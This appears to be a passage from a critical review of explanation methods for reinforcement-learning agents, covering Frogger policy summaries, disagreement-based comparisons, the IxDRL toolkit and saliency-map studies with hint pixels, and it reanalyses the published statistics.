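| Summary | Time: optimized | Time: high-vision | Time: fear-water | Practice: optimized | Practice: high-vision | Practice: fear-water |
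|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High points | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Low points | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Certain choices | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Uncertain choices | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Frequent situations | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Rare situations | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| High and low points | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
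| Certain and uncertain choices | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Frequent and rare situations | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| One of each type | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| One sequence | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that no summary worked for every agent, as the row for rare situations illustrates. Viewers of those clips matched the optimized agent's record on practice almost perfectly (0.00) but did badly on the other two agents (0.75 and 0.73).

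The second conclusion is that showing only good or only bad moments misleads people. People who saw only high points, or only choices the agent was certain about, were far off about where the high-vision agent spends its time (0.70 in both cases), probably because the clips left out most of its long waits on the road. Their ratings of the level it could reach were also far from its record, with Hellinger distances of 0.95 and 0.91, compared with 0.48 for low points and 0.52 for uncertain choices. But low points made the optimized agent look worse than it was, and people who saw them tended to think that all three agents failed about equally.

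A mixture of frequent and rare situations did best on the practice question. It had the lowest divergence for the fear-water agent and came within 0.01 of the lowest for the other two. It still ranks first without the fear-water agent, whose practice scores are hard to interpret. It was unremarkable on the time question, where its divergence averaged about 0.28 across the three agents, compared with 0.15 for the mixture of certain and uncertain choices.

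The summary with one clip of each type was the most varied and had six clips instead of four, yet Sequeira and Gervasio report that it gave viewers poor perceptions of the agents overall. They suggest that so many kinds of moment confused people. Half of its clips also showed rare, uncertain or unfavourable situations, which may have led viewers to underrate the agents. Viewers did better on the time question than the overall finding implies, with the second-lowest average divergence, 0.17. The summary failed most clearly when viewers had to compare the agents with one another.

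Sequeira and Gervasio made that comparison separately, because seeing three players side by side may affect the rating each one gets. They checked whether the three agents' average ratings were in the same proportions as their actual results. The summary with one of each type had a divergence of 0.52 for level and 0.24 for help, where 0 is a perfect match. The mixture of frequent and rare situations scored 0.06 on both. Certain choices alone scored 0.09 and 0.02, so clips of an agent's most certain choices can support a sound comparison between agents even when they give a wrong idea of one agent's habits. Frequent situations alone scored 0.00 on level and 0.73 on help, while rare situations alone scored 0.92 and 0.03.

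The single sequence also did well in the comparison, with 0.12 for level and 0.02 for help. Its viewers were the most confident, and viewers of the summary with one of each type were the least. The difference between those two groups was statistically clear, but the test across all eleven summaries did not meet the study's threshold.

The rankings are somewhat uncertain because no test shows that one summary's answers were more accurate than another's, and the divergences have no margins of error. The significance tests show only that different clips led to different answers. Unlike Amir and Amir's study, this one also had no comparison group that watched random clips. The summary of frequent situations is the nearest substitute, since a random clip will usually show something common. It did quite well, with a lower average divergence on practice than any summary except the mixture of frequent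 and rare situations, so part of that mixture's success may come from showing ordinary play.

### Why "the river" counted as a wrong answer

Sequeira and Gervasio's published figures reveal a problem with the practice measure that they do not discuss. Cars killed the fear-water agent but the river never did, so the answer key assigns no need for practice to the river and assigns it instead to the road and the grass beside it. Viewers' answers therefore moved further from the key the more they chose the river.

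Yet the agent's designed limitation was an exaggerated penalty for dying in the river. Sequeira and Gervasio say in their discussion that viewers wrongly thought this agent needed practice everywhere, when it had the most difficulty jumping onto logs. The scoring therefore counted "the river" as a mistake even though, by their description, it was the best answer available.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the key puts all the weight on one region, the road. Viewers who all choose only the river get a divergence of 1, the worst possible, while viewers who have no idea and spread their answers evenly over the four regions get 0.55. The group that found the agent's real problem therefore scores much worse than the group that learned nothing. The actual practice scores for the fear-water agent ranged from 0.44 to 0.80, and these scores alone are not enough to tell which kind of mistake, if any,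 the viewers were making.

The share of viewers who chose the river for this agent did not differ significantly between the eleven kinds of summary, so there is no sign that any one kind led to a good diagnosis. But the scores are not good evidence that the summaries failed.

A count of deaths measures where an agent gets killed, which depends on where it goes. A better measure would be how often the agent gets through a region. For the river, that could be the share of frogs that reach a lilypad after reaching the middle strip. The fear-water agent would score zero, and the key would match Sequeira and Gervasio's own description of it.

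The conversion into shares causes a smaller problem, because the resulting score cannot distinguish "needs practice everywhere" from "needs no practice", although the questionnaire told people to select nothing if a player needed none. The conversion uses the same softmax rule that the agents used to choose actions, in which only the differences between numbers matter. Each region therefore gets a share of one quarter whether every viewer ticks all four regions for an agent or no viewer ticks any.

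### A score that hardly depends on the viewers

The level and help scores for the fear-water agent have a more serious defect. Sequeira and Gervasio put the viewers' ratings and the agent's results on a scale from 0 to 1, represented each as a normal curve, and measured the Hellinger distance between the two curves. For this agent, the distance was 0.98 or 0.99 for both questions and all eleven summaries. Almost any set of answers would have produced distances this large, so they don't show that viewers failed to understand the agent. The calculation that follows is not in the study.

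Nishiyama (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for the Hellinger Distance*, gives the formula for two normal curves. With $m_V$ and $\sigma_V$ for the mean and spread of the viewers' ratings, and $m_A$ and $\sigma_A$ for those of the agent's results, it is

$$H^2 = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\,\sigma_V\,\sigma_A}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_A^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(m_V-m_A)^2}{4(\sigma_V^2+\sigma_A^2)}\right)$$

The exponential equals 1 if the viewers' average is exactly right and gets smaller as the average moves away from the truth. The square root depends only on the two spreads. If $\sigma_A$ approaches 0 while the viewers still disagree a little, the square root approaches 0 too. The product then also approaches 0, so $H$ approaches 1 however accurate the viewers' average is.

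Every test game the fear-water agent played ended on level 1 with all three lives lost, so its results had no spread. The next table gives the distance for two groups of viewers, assuming their ratings have a spread of 0.25. The first group's average is exactly right, and the second's is wrong by half the scale.

| Spread of the agent's results | Distance if viewers are right on average | Distance if they are wrong by half the scale |
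|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| 0.025 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 0.0025 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 0.00025 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a large spread, the distance separates good answers from bad ones, but by the fourth row the two groups score 0.98 and 0.99, matching the published table. A normal curve can't have zero spread, so the original calculation probably used a tiny positive number instead, which would explain why the published distances stop just short of 1.

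Another of the study's measures reflects better on the viewers. It compares agents using only averages, so the missing spread does not affect it. On the help question, its divergence was 0.06 or lower for seven of the eleven summaries, a match to the record that was possible only if viewers rated the fear-water agent as the one most in need of help. But the Hellinger distance for that agent on the same question was 0.99 in those seven groups of viewers.

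The scores of the other two agents are more informative, but they too mix accuracy with something irrelevant, namely how closely the viewers' spread matches the agent's. The viewers' spread measures how much they disagree, while the agent's spread measures how much its results vary from game to game, so there is no reason for the two to be equal. Suppose an agent's results have a spread of 0.2. If a group of viewers has an average that is exactly right and a spread of only 0.02, because nearly all of them agree, its distance is 0.75. If a group has a spread of 0.2 but its average is wrong by 0.4, or more than one and a half points on the five-point scale, its distance is 0.63, which counts as better. The average error, with a margin of uncertainty, would have been easier to interpret.

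### The lives that the practice measure left out

The practice measure ignores lives lost to the move limit, which made up 70% of the high-vision agent's losses. Its answer key is therefore based on the remaining 1,299 deaths, 32% of which happened in the river. Most of the agent's time-outs probably happened on the road, where it spent most of its time. If none happened in the river, the river accounts for only about 10% of the lives it lost. "The road" is the best answer either way, so this omission matters less than the omission of the fear-water agent's river deaths. But it gives the river too much weight and leaves the main consequence of the agent's badly set sensor out of the key.

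The help measure does include time-outs, so the two measures differ on whether running out of moves counts as a failure. The videos also made these failures hard to notice because they hid the number of moves left. In a five-second clip, a slow frog with 80 moves left looks the same as one about to run out and lose a life. A viewer might see that the high-vision agent was slow without realising that it lost lives as a result.

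### Was the fear-water agent too monotonous?

Sequeira and Gervasio explain the fear-water agent's poor scores differently. They argue that a summary can be only as rich as the behaviour it draws on, and that this agent did so little that no element captured anything distinctive. If all of an agent's states have similar values, its highest-valued moments look like its lowest-valued ones, and if it always acts the same way, it has no uncertain moments to show.

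Some of the evidence for this does not depend on the faulty scores. Viewers rated the fear-water agent much the same whichever summary they saw, while their ratings of the other agents depended much more on the summary. For the level question, the effect size on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.07 for the fear-water agent, 0.32 for the optimized agent and 0.39 for the high-vision agent. The figures for the help question were almost the same. The program also found only two certain choices and two low points for the fear-water agent, too few to fill a summary of four clips without repeating a state.

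Other figures fit the explanation less well. The fear-water agent had more uncertain choices (14, against 8 for the optimized agent and 13 for the high-vision agent) and many more rare situations (35, against 8 and 20). Sequeira and Gervasio report that it was very uncertain when it was on the logs. Clips of the frog hesitating on a log might have revealed its problem, but the clips came only from test games, whereas the counts that identified the uncertain states also included training games. The agent neither drowned nor reached a lilypad in any test game, so it probably never went onto the river.

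Another element of the program gave a more direct clue. It flags high points that are missing from the designer's list of goals, which for Frogger consisted of states with a lilypad straight ahead. It flagged all three of the fear-water agent's high points and none of the other agents'. This finding comes close to the designed limitation, since it shows that the agent had come to value something other than what the designer wanted. Viewers did not see this element, so the study cannot show whether it would have helped them.

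Sequeira and Gervasio also propose some improvements to the videos. Figures on the agent's overall performance could stop people from generalising too far from a handful of clips, and a short caption could explain why the program chose each one. Captions seem especially relevant to the summary with one clip of each type, because its viewers could not know that one clip showed a typical moment and the next a rare one.

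### The later toolkit for neural networks

The Frogger program relies on counting visits to each state, which is impractical for agents that play from pixels. Following a forerunner by Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022), in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the approach reached deep reinforcement learning as a public toolkit, which Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IxDRL*, describe. It replaces the counts with quantities calculated from the agent's neural networks, and gives each moment of play a score between −1 and 1 on up to seven dimensions:

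- Value is how good the agent expects its situation to be.
- Confidence is 1 − 2ξ, where ξ is the evenness measure from the Frogger study, now applied to the probabilities that the network gives to each action.
- Goal conduciveness is how fast the value is rising or falling.
- Incongruity is the gap between what the agent expected and what happened.
- Riskiness is how much worse a wrong action would be than the right one.
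- Stochasticity is how much the outcome of the same action varies.
- Familiarity is how well several separately trained models agree about what will happen next.

The toolkit only partly solves the problem of monotonous agents. It rescales each agent's values so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1. An agent whose values hardly differ will still show highs and lows, but those may mean very little.

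Sequeira and Gervasio applied it to an agent that played Breakout, one that controlled a simulated one-legged hopping robot, and one that fought battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. For Breakout, they collected 1,000 stretches of play, each ending with a lost life, and an algorithm grouped them by their average scores on the dimensions. The algorithm had no access to points or lives, but the five groups matched recognisable situations. In one group of 70, the agent always cleared the bricks at both sides, so that the ball bounced along the top and destroyed the wall from above. In another group of 63, it always lost the ball in the same place on the right.

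For StarCraft II, Sequeira and Gervasio looked for the causes of unusual scores. The agent's confidence was normally very high when it commanded its aircraft, which the enemy could not shoot down, but in one battle it suddenly dropped. The replay showed the aircraft turning away from their usual target while the ground troops attacked enemy soldiers. Sequeira and Gervasio concluded that the aircraft had to help the troops, and suggested changing the reward function so that ground troops stay out of fights when aircraft are available. They did not report trying this, so it is unknown whether the diagnosis would lead to a better agent.

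Sequeira and Gervasio deliberately did not train these agents as well as possible, and the StarCraft II agent destroyed its main target in only 36% of battles. As with Amir and Amir's half-trained agents, there was no independent record of their weaknesses. Sequeira and Gervasio interpreted the results by watching replays and consulting game statistics, and did not run a user study. The toolkit is also meant for designers who are experts in reinforcement learning, a different audience from the Frogger viewers, so the viewers' answers are little evidence of how well it would work for those designers.

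## Comparing two limited agents where they would act differently

Viewers of Sequeira and Gervasio's Frogger videos saw three agents side by side, but the program chose each agent's clips without regard to the others. If one agent appeared on the road and another on the river, viewers could not tell what either would have done in the other's place. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir put two agents in the same situation. Their program, DISAGREEMENTS, finds moments when the agents would choose different actions and shows what happens to each afterwards.

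### The Frogger agents

Amitai and Amir trained three agents with Sequeira and Gervasio's software:

| Agent | Training games | Rewards | Designed limitation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2,000 | Default | None | 110,000 |
| LimitedVision | 2,000 | Default | Shortened sight | 55,000 |
| Mid-range | 1,000 | Default | Half the training | 50,000 |

None of the study's agents had a harsher penalty, so none corresponds to the fear-water agent. LimitedVision has the opposite problem to the high-vision agent, but the paper describes it only as "lower perception of incoming cars" and doesn't give a range in pixels. Sequeira and Gervasio's best agent detected cars only one move above or below it. If that is also the default range in this study, an agent with a shorter range would often jump into a lane with no warning of cars.

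LimitedVision and Mid-range are a useful pair because they have similar scores for different reasons. But each average comes from only ten games, whereas Sequeira and Gervasio tested their agents on 2,000. If scores varied from game to game with a standard deviation of, say, 15,000, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be about 6,700, which is larger than the gap of 5,000. The Expert is clearly the best player, but the order of the other two is less certain.

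### Finding the disagreements

The program needs both agents' Q-values and a simulator that it can rewind. It works as follows:

1. One agent, the leader, plays the game and always takes the action with its highest Q-value.
2. In every state, the program looks up what the other agent, the disagreer, would do there.
3. If the two actions differ, the program marks the state and lets the disagreer play on from it for a fixed number of steps (five in Frogger).
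4. The program rewinds to the marked state, and the leader continues until the next disagreement.
5. After ten games, the program scores all the disagreements and picks five for the video.
6. The agents swap roles and the program repeats the process.

Swapping roles matters because the leader alone determines which states the game reaches. If the leader rarely survives the road, few disagreements on the river will turn up.

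Two agents' Q-values may be on different scales, so the program first rescales each agent's values to run from 0 to 1:

$$Q' = \frac{Q-\min Q}{\max Q-\min Q}, \qquad V(s)=\max_a Q'(s,a)$$

If $x$ is the state the leader reaches after the fixed number of steps and $y$ is the state the disagreer reaches, the importance of the disagreement is

$$I = \big|\,[V_L(x)+V_D(x)] - [V_L(y)+V_D(y)]\,\big|$$

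where $V_L$ is the leader's valuation and $V_D$ the disagreer's. The 2021 version of *I Don't Think So* also considers a score based on the marked state alone, which measures how much better each agent rates its own action than the other's. The trouble with that score is that two agents can disagree strongly and still end up in the same place a few steps later, for example if one overtakes a car on the left and the other on the right.

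To keep the clips varied, the program rejects a clip that starts or ends in the same state as one it has already chosen, or that shares more than three states with it. It also rejects disagreements in which the agents are back in the same state one step before the end. A Frogger clip shows the marked state, the four states before it and the five after it. Both agents appear together, marked with rectangles of different colours. The video runs slowly enough for viewers to follow both.

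### An example with invented Q-values

The numbers in this example do not come from the study. The Expert is the leader and LimitedVision is the disagreer. The frog is on the road, and a car is approaching in the lane above. The Expert detects the car, but it is outside LimitedVision's range, so LimitedVision's upward feature is "empty".

| Action | Expert's Q-value | LimitedVision's Q-value |
|---|---|---|
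| Up | 1,600 | 2,600 |
| Right | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| Left | 2,800 | 2,300 |
| Down | 2,200 | 1,900 |

The Expert goes right and LimitedVision goes up, so the program marks the state. Five steps later, the Expert has avoided the car and reached the middle strip of grass. LimitedVision has jumped in front of the car and lost a life, and its new frog is near the bottom of the screen. Suppose the Expert's Q-values range from 0 to 5,000 over the whole game and LimitedVision's from 0 to 4,000.

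| Position after five steps | Expert's valuation | LimitedVision's valuation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle strip (Expert's route) | 4,000 / 5,000 = 0.80 | 3,000 / 4,000 = 0.75 | 1.55 |
| Near the bottom (LimitedVision's route) | 2,000 / 5,000 = 0.40 | 1,800 / 4,000 = 0.45 | 0.85 |

The importance is 1.55 − 0.85 = 0.70. If the agents also disagree about whether to go left then up or up then left, they may finish in neighbouring positions with totals of 1.50 and 1.48. That disagreement has an importance of only 0.02, so the program will probably leave it out.

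HIGHLIGHTS, the baseline in the study, would probably leave out the moment with the car. The version Amitai and Amir used scores a state by the gap between the best and second-best Q-values, and that gap is only 200 here for both agents. If both agents have a gap of 2,000 whenever a lilypad is straight ahead, both summaries will be full of successful jumps onto lilypads. The agents will look equally good, although one of them regularly jumps in front of cars.

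Short sight makes this worse, because LimitedVision's Q-values are the same whether the lane above is empty or has a car just out of range, so they cannot identify the dangerous cases. DISAGREEMENTS can find these cases only because the other agent sees the car. If neither agent could see it, both would jump, and the program would not mark the state.

### Choosing the better Frogger player

Amitai and Amir recruited 74 people through Mechanical Turk and paid them $3 each, plus ten cents for every correct answer. Each person chose the better player in each of the three pairs of agents. One group watched separate HIGHLIGHTS videos of the two agents, and the other watched two DISAGREEMENTS videos, one with each agent as the leader. Every video had five clips.

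The group that watched disagreements did better on all three pairs. The 2021 version reports the differences as rank-biserial correlations, which for right-or-wrong answers equal the difference between the two groups' success rates:

| Pair | Advantage of DISAGREEMENTS | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and LimitedVision | 49 percentage points | 0.000016 |
| Expert and Mid-range | 49 percentage points | 0.000017 |
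| LimitedVision and Mid-range | 24 percentage points | 0.018 |

These effects are large, but one unlucky clip may account for part of the gap. The Expert's HIGHLIGHTS video showed it hopping between logs, and some viewers called it "very indecisive". Everyone in that group saw the same clip, so adding viewers would not have averaged out its effect. Amitai and Amir had checked beforehand that HIGHLIGHTS works for Frogger agents with very different skill levels, so the baseline can be useful in this game.

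The two groups' videos also differed in more than the choice of moments, because DISAGREEMENTS put both agents on one screen and slowed the video down. Testing a group that saw both agents together at randomly chosen moments would have shown how much of the benefit came from the selection.

Participants only had to say which agent was better. They could correctly prefer LimitedVision to Mid-range without realising that the first had poor sight and the second too little training. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their videos and about equally confident in their answers, so neither rating would have revealed the difference in accuracy.

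### Drivers with different goals

A second experiment used a simulated motorway, where the agent controls one car and has no destination. Amitai and Amir trained three agents for 2,000 runs each with a neural-network form of Q-learning and rewarded all of them for avoiding collisions. They also rewarded ClearLane for speed and distance from the car in front, SocialDistance for distance from the nearest few cars, and FastRight for speed and driving in the right-hand lane. The 45 participants saw both types of summary and judged which agent in a pair showed more of a given trait. The correct answers were based on the agents' reward functions.

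The results were weaker than in Frogger. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better when people compared FastRight with SocialDistance (p = 0.014), but mainly because SocialDistance's HIGHLIGHTS clips all happened to show it in the right-hand lane. On one question about ClearLane and FastRight, DISAGREEMENTS did somewhat worse, though not significantly. The DISAGREEMENTS clips showed ClearLane with no cars ahead in its lane, so it drove faster than FastRight and seemed less concerned about keeping its distance.

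The importance formula may also work badly for agents with different goals, a problem the paper does not discuss. The formula adds the two agents' valuations of each outcome, so opposite preferences can cancel out. Suppose FastRight ends up in a crowded right-hand lane and SocialDistance in an empty lane further left. If FastRight values these outcomes at 0.9 and 0.5, and SocialDistance values them at 0.4 and 0.8, both totals are 1.3 and the importance is 0, even though this disagreement shows how their goals differ. The same could happen at the river's edge if someone compared the Expert with a fear-water agent. Adding the sizes of the two agents' preferences instead would avoid the problem, and would give 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 in this case.

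### Old and new versions of an agent

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) included the missing comparison with random situations. Their agents moved around a grid where a blue ball was worth 4 points, a green ball 2, a red ball −2, a lava square −3 and each step −0.1. They trained six agents with different weights on these items, such as a strong or weak aversion to lava, but judged all six by the original scoring rule.

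The 280 participants watched an agent and corrected its moves. The program then offered them whichever similar agent agreed best with their corrections, as though it had updated the first one. Over five rounds, one group received only a notice of each update. The other three groups saw the old and new agents side by side on the board they had just corrected, a random board, or the board where the two agents' scores differed most.

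People who saw the board with the largest difference were the best at judging which agent was better across 18 test boards. They did better than the random-board group (p < 0.0001), and both groups saw the agents side by side, so the choice of board helped. When an update made the agent worse, the largest-difference group chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had corrected. Satisfaction was nearly the same in these two groups, at 4.90 and 4.98 out of 7.

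This is good evidence for showing people contrasts, but it does not validate the DISAGREEMENTS formula, because Solomon and colleagues chose the board using the true scoring rule rather than the agents' own valuations. Choosing it this way avoids the cancellation problem but requires knowing the right reward function in advance.

### What the clips leave out

A clip of LimitedVision jumping in front of a car does not show why it jumped. The agent may not have detected the car, may have had too little training in that situation, or may have had too small a penalty for dying. An experimenter could investigate by moving the car closer one step at a time and recording when the agent's action changes. Selecting more clips where the agents disagree would not replace this test, because all three faults can produce the same jump.

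Some of the later work adds information about the agent's reasons. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, adapted the method to a single agent. Their videos show what follows from its chosen action and what would have followed from its second-best one, after which it plays normally for seven steps. They combined these videos with reward decomposition and tested people on three driving agents:

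| Agent | Changing lanes | High speed | Right-hand lane | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 | −3 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 1 | −3 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 5 | −3 |

Participants said which of two rewards an agent gave more weight to. In the first study, with 115 people, the average share of correct answers was 31% with ordinary clips, 42% with the alternative outcomes, 45% with reward decomposition and 64% with both. In a second study, 49 people tried all three new explanations, and the averages were similar, at 40%, 48% and 63% in the same order. The combination helped, but the individual methods may not have, because their scores were below the 50% that guessing between two rewards would give if there were no other answer option. Amitai and colleagues nevertheless describe both methods as better than random. In the second study, 26 of the 49 people ranked the combination last.

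*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a test in which people had to find the cause of a fault. The researchers joined two trained driving policies with a switch. In one version, the car drove normally until it was in the second lane and above another car on the screen, and from then on it tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students looked for the trigger, eight by requesting clips that matched conditions they chose from menus and five by watching up to 40 HIGHLIGHTS clips. The groups are too small for a firm comparison of the two tools, but the task, unlike the Frogger comparison, required an exact answer about when the behaviour changes.

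Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) also studied short sight in *SySLLM*, an early version of *From Actions to Words*. They trained two agents to find a key and unlock a door in a grid. One saw everything in front of it and succeeded in 93% of games, while the other saw only a 3-by-3 area and succeeded in 77%. A language model read descriptions of 50 games by each agent and wrote a summary. It wrote that the short-sighted agent reacted only to nearby objects, which comes close to naming the designed limitation. But the descriptions covered only what the agent could see, so the model had a clue to the limit that someone watching a video of the whole grid would not have.

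Of the 192 people in the user study, 75.5% thought the written summaries were better than HIGHLIGHTS videos for understanding an agent's overall behaviour. However, their accuracy in matching a summary to the right agent did not differ significantly between the two formats. For the short-sighted agent, readers of the text were significantly more confident than viewers of the video, but not significantly more accurate.

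## Breakout agents that were given the answer in extra pixels

In 2018, Greydanus and colleagues added pixels to Breakout's screen to show an agent the right move. They were testing whether their saliency maps would expose an agent that relied on those pixels. In a 2017 workshop version of the paper, they describe this as a "more controlled setting" for checking that the maps reflect what an agent attends to, though they also call the example contrived.

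### Two agents trained to copy an expert

Greydanus and colleagues started with strong expert agents for Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, which had learned from reward over 40 million frames. At the top of every frame, they added a row of "hint pixels", one for each action, and lit the pixel for the expert's preferred action. They then trained two new agents for each game to predict what the expert would do. One saw the true hints, and the other, the control agent, saw random values in the same place. The researchers call the first the overfit agent, but "hint agent" is easier to remember.

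Training stopped after 3 million frames. By then all the agents matched or beat the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell a hint agent from a control agent by watching them play.

Both agents learned from an expert's actions rather than from reward. Training compared each prediction with the expert's action and adjusted the network to make that action more likely, much as one trains an image classifier. This makes the hints unusually easy to learn, because the lit pixel is the answer. An agent learning from reward would have to find out by trial and error that following the lit pixel earns points. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about shortcuts that agents learn from reward.

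The control agent must have learned from the game itself, since random pixels contain nothing about the right move. It's less certain what the hint agent used, because it could also see the ball, the paddle and the bricks, and nothing forced it to ignore them. Lighting the wrong pixel and checking whether the agent follows it would test this directly, but the paper reports no such test. Greydanus (2017), in *visualize atari*, published trained agents along with the code, so the test should be easy to run.

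A high score can't show which cues an agent relies on. *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) added a similar cue, a progress bar, to a version of Pong with no randomness. The bar counted the frames, so an agent could in principle play well by reading it and ignoring the ball. The study trained agents with different parts of the screen hidden, and almost none of them lost any reward during training, whichever cues they had.

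### From a blurred patch to a saliency map

Greydanus and colleagues' method blurs the current frame one patch at a time. If $I$ is the frame and $A$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, the altered frame is

$$I' = I \odot (1-M) + A \odot M$$

The mask $M$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, highest at the centre of the patch and fading outwards. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The resulting image is blurred at the centre of the patch and normal elsewhere. A plain grey square would also hide the patch, but its edges could look like a new object to the network.

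The network gives each action $a$ a score $u_a$, and the softmax rule turns the scores into probabilities. The saliency of the patch is half the sum of the squared changes in the scores:

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left[u_a(I) - u_a(I')\right]^2$$

The program repeats this at every fifth pixel in each direction, so a frame of 80 by 80 pixels needs 256 blurred versions instead of 6,400. It then enlarges the grid of results and lays it over the game as a colour.

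Suppose an agent has only two actions, left and right, with these invented scores:

| Blurred patch | Score for left | Score for right | Probability of left | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.5 | 82% | – |
| Hint pixels | 0.4 | 1.7 | 21% | 2.00 |
| Ball | 1.8 | 0.7 | 75% | 0.04 |
| Displayed points total | 0.0 | −1.5 | 82% | 4.00 |

Blurring the hint pixels changes the scores by 1.6 and 1.2, so their saliency is (2.56 + 1.44)/2 = 2.00. This is far higher than the ball's saliency, as it should be for an agent that follows the hints. But the points total has the highest saliency of all, because blurring it lowers both scores by 2, even though this leaves the agent's choice unchanged.

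Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) identified this weakness in *Explain Your Move* and proposed a replacement, SARFA. It gives a patch a high score only if hiding the patch makes the chosen action less likely and has little effect on the balance among the other actions. The points total in the example would score 0. They also gave 40 chess players puzzles with maps of a chess program's reasoning. The players solved 57% of the puzzles without a map, 72% with SARFA maps and only 41% with maps made by the older formula, which often highlighted irrelevant pieces. SARFA does not help with every task, though. In the 2025 study by Towers and colleagues, people who used it to identify an agent's goal were right 22.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

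Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, found further evidence against the original formula. They replaced a trained network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the output layer, which most directly determines the action. A faithful map should change a great deal, but maps made with Greydanus and colleagues' method changed relatively little when only the output layer was randomized. When Huber and colleagues kept the blur but measured only the chosen action, the maps became much more sensitive to the output layer.

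The method may also favour hint pixels over the ball regardless of their importance, because the agents have a memory and the program blurs only the current frame. An agent can partly work out where the ball is from earlier frames, so blurring it once may have little effect even if the agent depends on it. Memory helps less with the hint, which can change from one frame to the next. Greydanus and colleagues suggest a similar reason why the maps for their strong Pong agent barely highlighted the approaching ball. Its path was so predictable that the agent hardly needed to check it.

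### What 31 students concluded

In all three games, the hint agents' maps differed clearly from the control agents' maps. To find out whether non-experts could use the maps, Greydanus and colleagues surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. In a blog post, Greydanus (2017) says they were engineering students with little or no experience of deep reinforcement learning.

The students watched a hint agent and a control agent play Breakout, answered multiple-choice questions, then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again. One question was which agent had the more robust strategy. The intended answer was the control agent, because it did not depend on hints. The paper gives percentages, from which the numbers of students follow:

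| Answer | Plain videos | Videos with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 11 (35.5%) | 18 (58.1%) |
| Hint agent | 15 (48.4%) | 8 (25.8%) |
| Can't tell | 5 (16.1%) | 5 (16.1%) |

The students also said what each agent mainly used to make its decisions. After watching the plain videos, 67.7% thought the hint agent used the ball. After seeing the maps, 67.7% named the hint pixels. Some still chose the ball, which the maps also highlighted in some frames.

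The maps evidently helped people notice the hint pixels, but it is less clear how much they helped people judge the agents. 21 students named the hint pixels as the hint agent's main cue, but only 18 chose the control agent as more robust, so at least three who named the hint pixels did not choose the control agent. Those students may not have seen why relying on the extra pixels was a problem.

The paper reports no significance test for the increase from 11 to 18, and the published totals aren't enough to calculate one. The same students answered twice, so the result depends on how many switched in each direction. If seven switched to the control agent and nobody switched away, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time. If ten switched to it and three switched away, the probability would be about 9%.

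All the students saw the plain videos before the ones with maps, so some might have improved just from seeing the clips a second time and knowing that the researchers would ask what the agents were using. Reversing the order would not have helped, because students who had seen the hint pixels light up would have remembered them when they watched the plain videos. The study needed a separate group that watched the plain videos twice. A second viewing alone probably wouldn't have led 21 people to name the hint pixels, but it could account for part of the change in the robustness answers.

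The survey also used only one pair of agents, and the hint agent was always "Agent 1". No student compared two sound agents, so the results can't show how often a map makes people suspect a flaw that isn't there.

### A cue that suits a saliency map

The hint pixels form a small, visible block that never moves and has no role in Breakout, so almost anyone can see that something is odd once a map highlights them. Most flaws would be harder to spot this way. For example, the Space Invaders agent that Olson and colleagues later built had something missing from its input, which a map cannot highlight.

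Research on image classifiers shows how much the type of cue matters. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on pictures with a planted cue, such as a hospital's tag on X-rays of one age group. To verify that each flawed network used its cue, they first added the cue to new pictures and counted how often the prediction changed to the matching class. They classed a network as flawed if the prediction changed more than 85% of the time and as normal if it changed less than 10% of the time. The hint-pixel study had no such check.

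The maps that Adebayo and colleagues tested highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but often also when the network didn't. They were unreliable when the cue was a blurred background, which has no distinct shape to highlight. In a study with 200 people, those who saw maps of a flawed network gave it a median rating of 3 out of 5 for readiness to use, whether or not they knew that it might rely on a false cue. People who saw no explanation gave it 4, so the maps made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the network. The study used different map methods and applied them to classifiers, so the results don't apply directly to game-playing agents, but they suggest that the hint pixels were an easy case.

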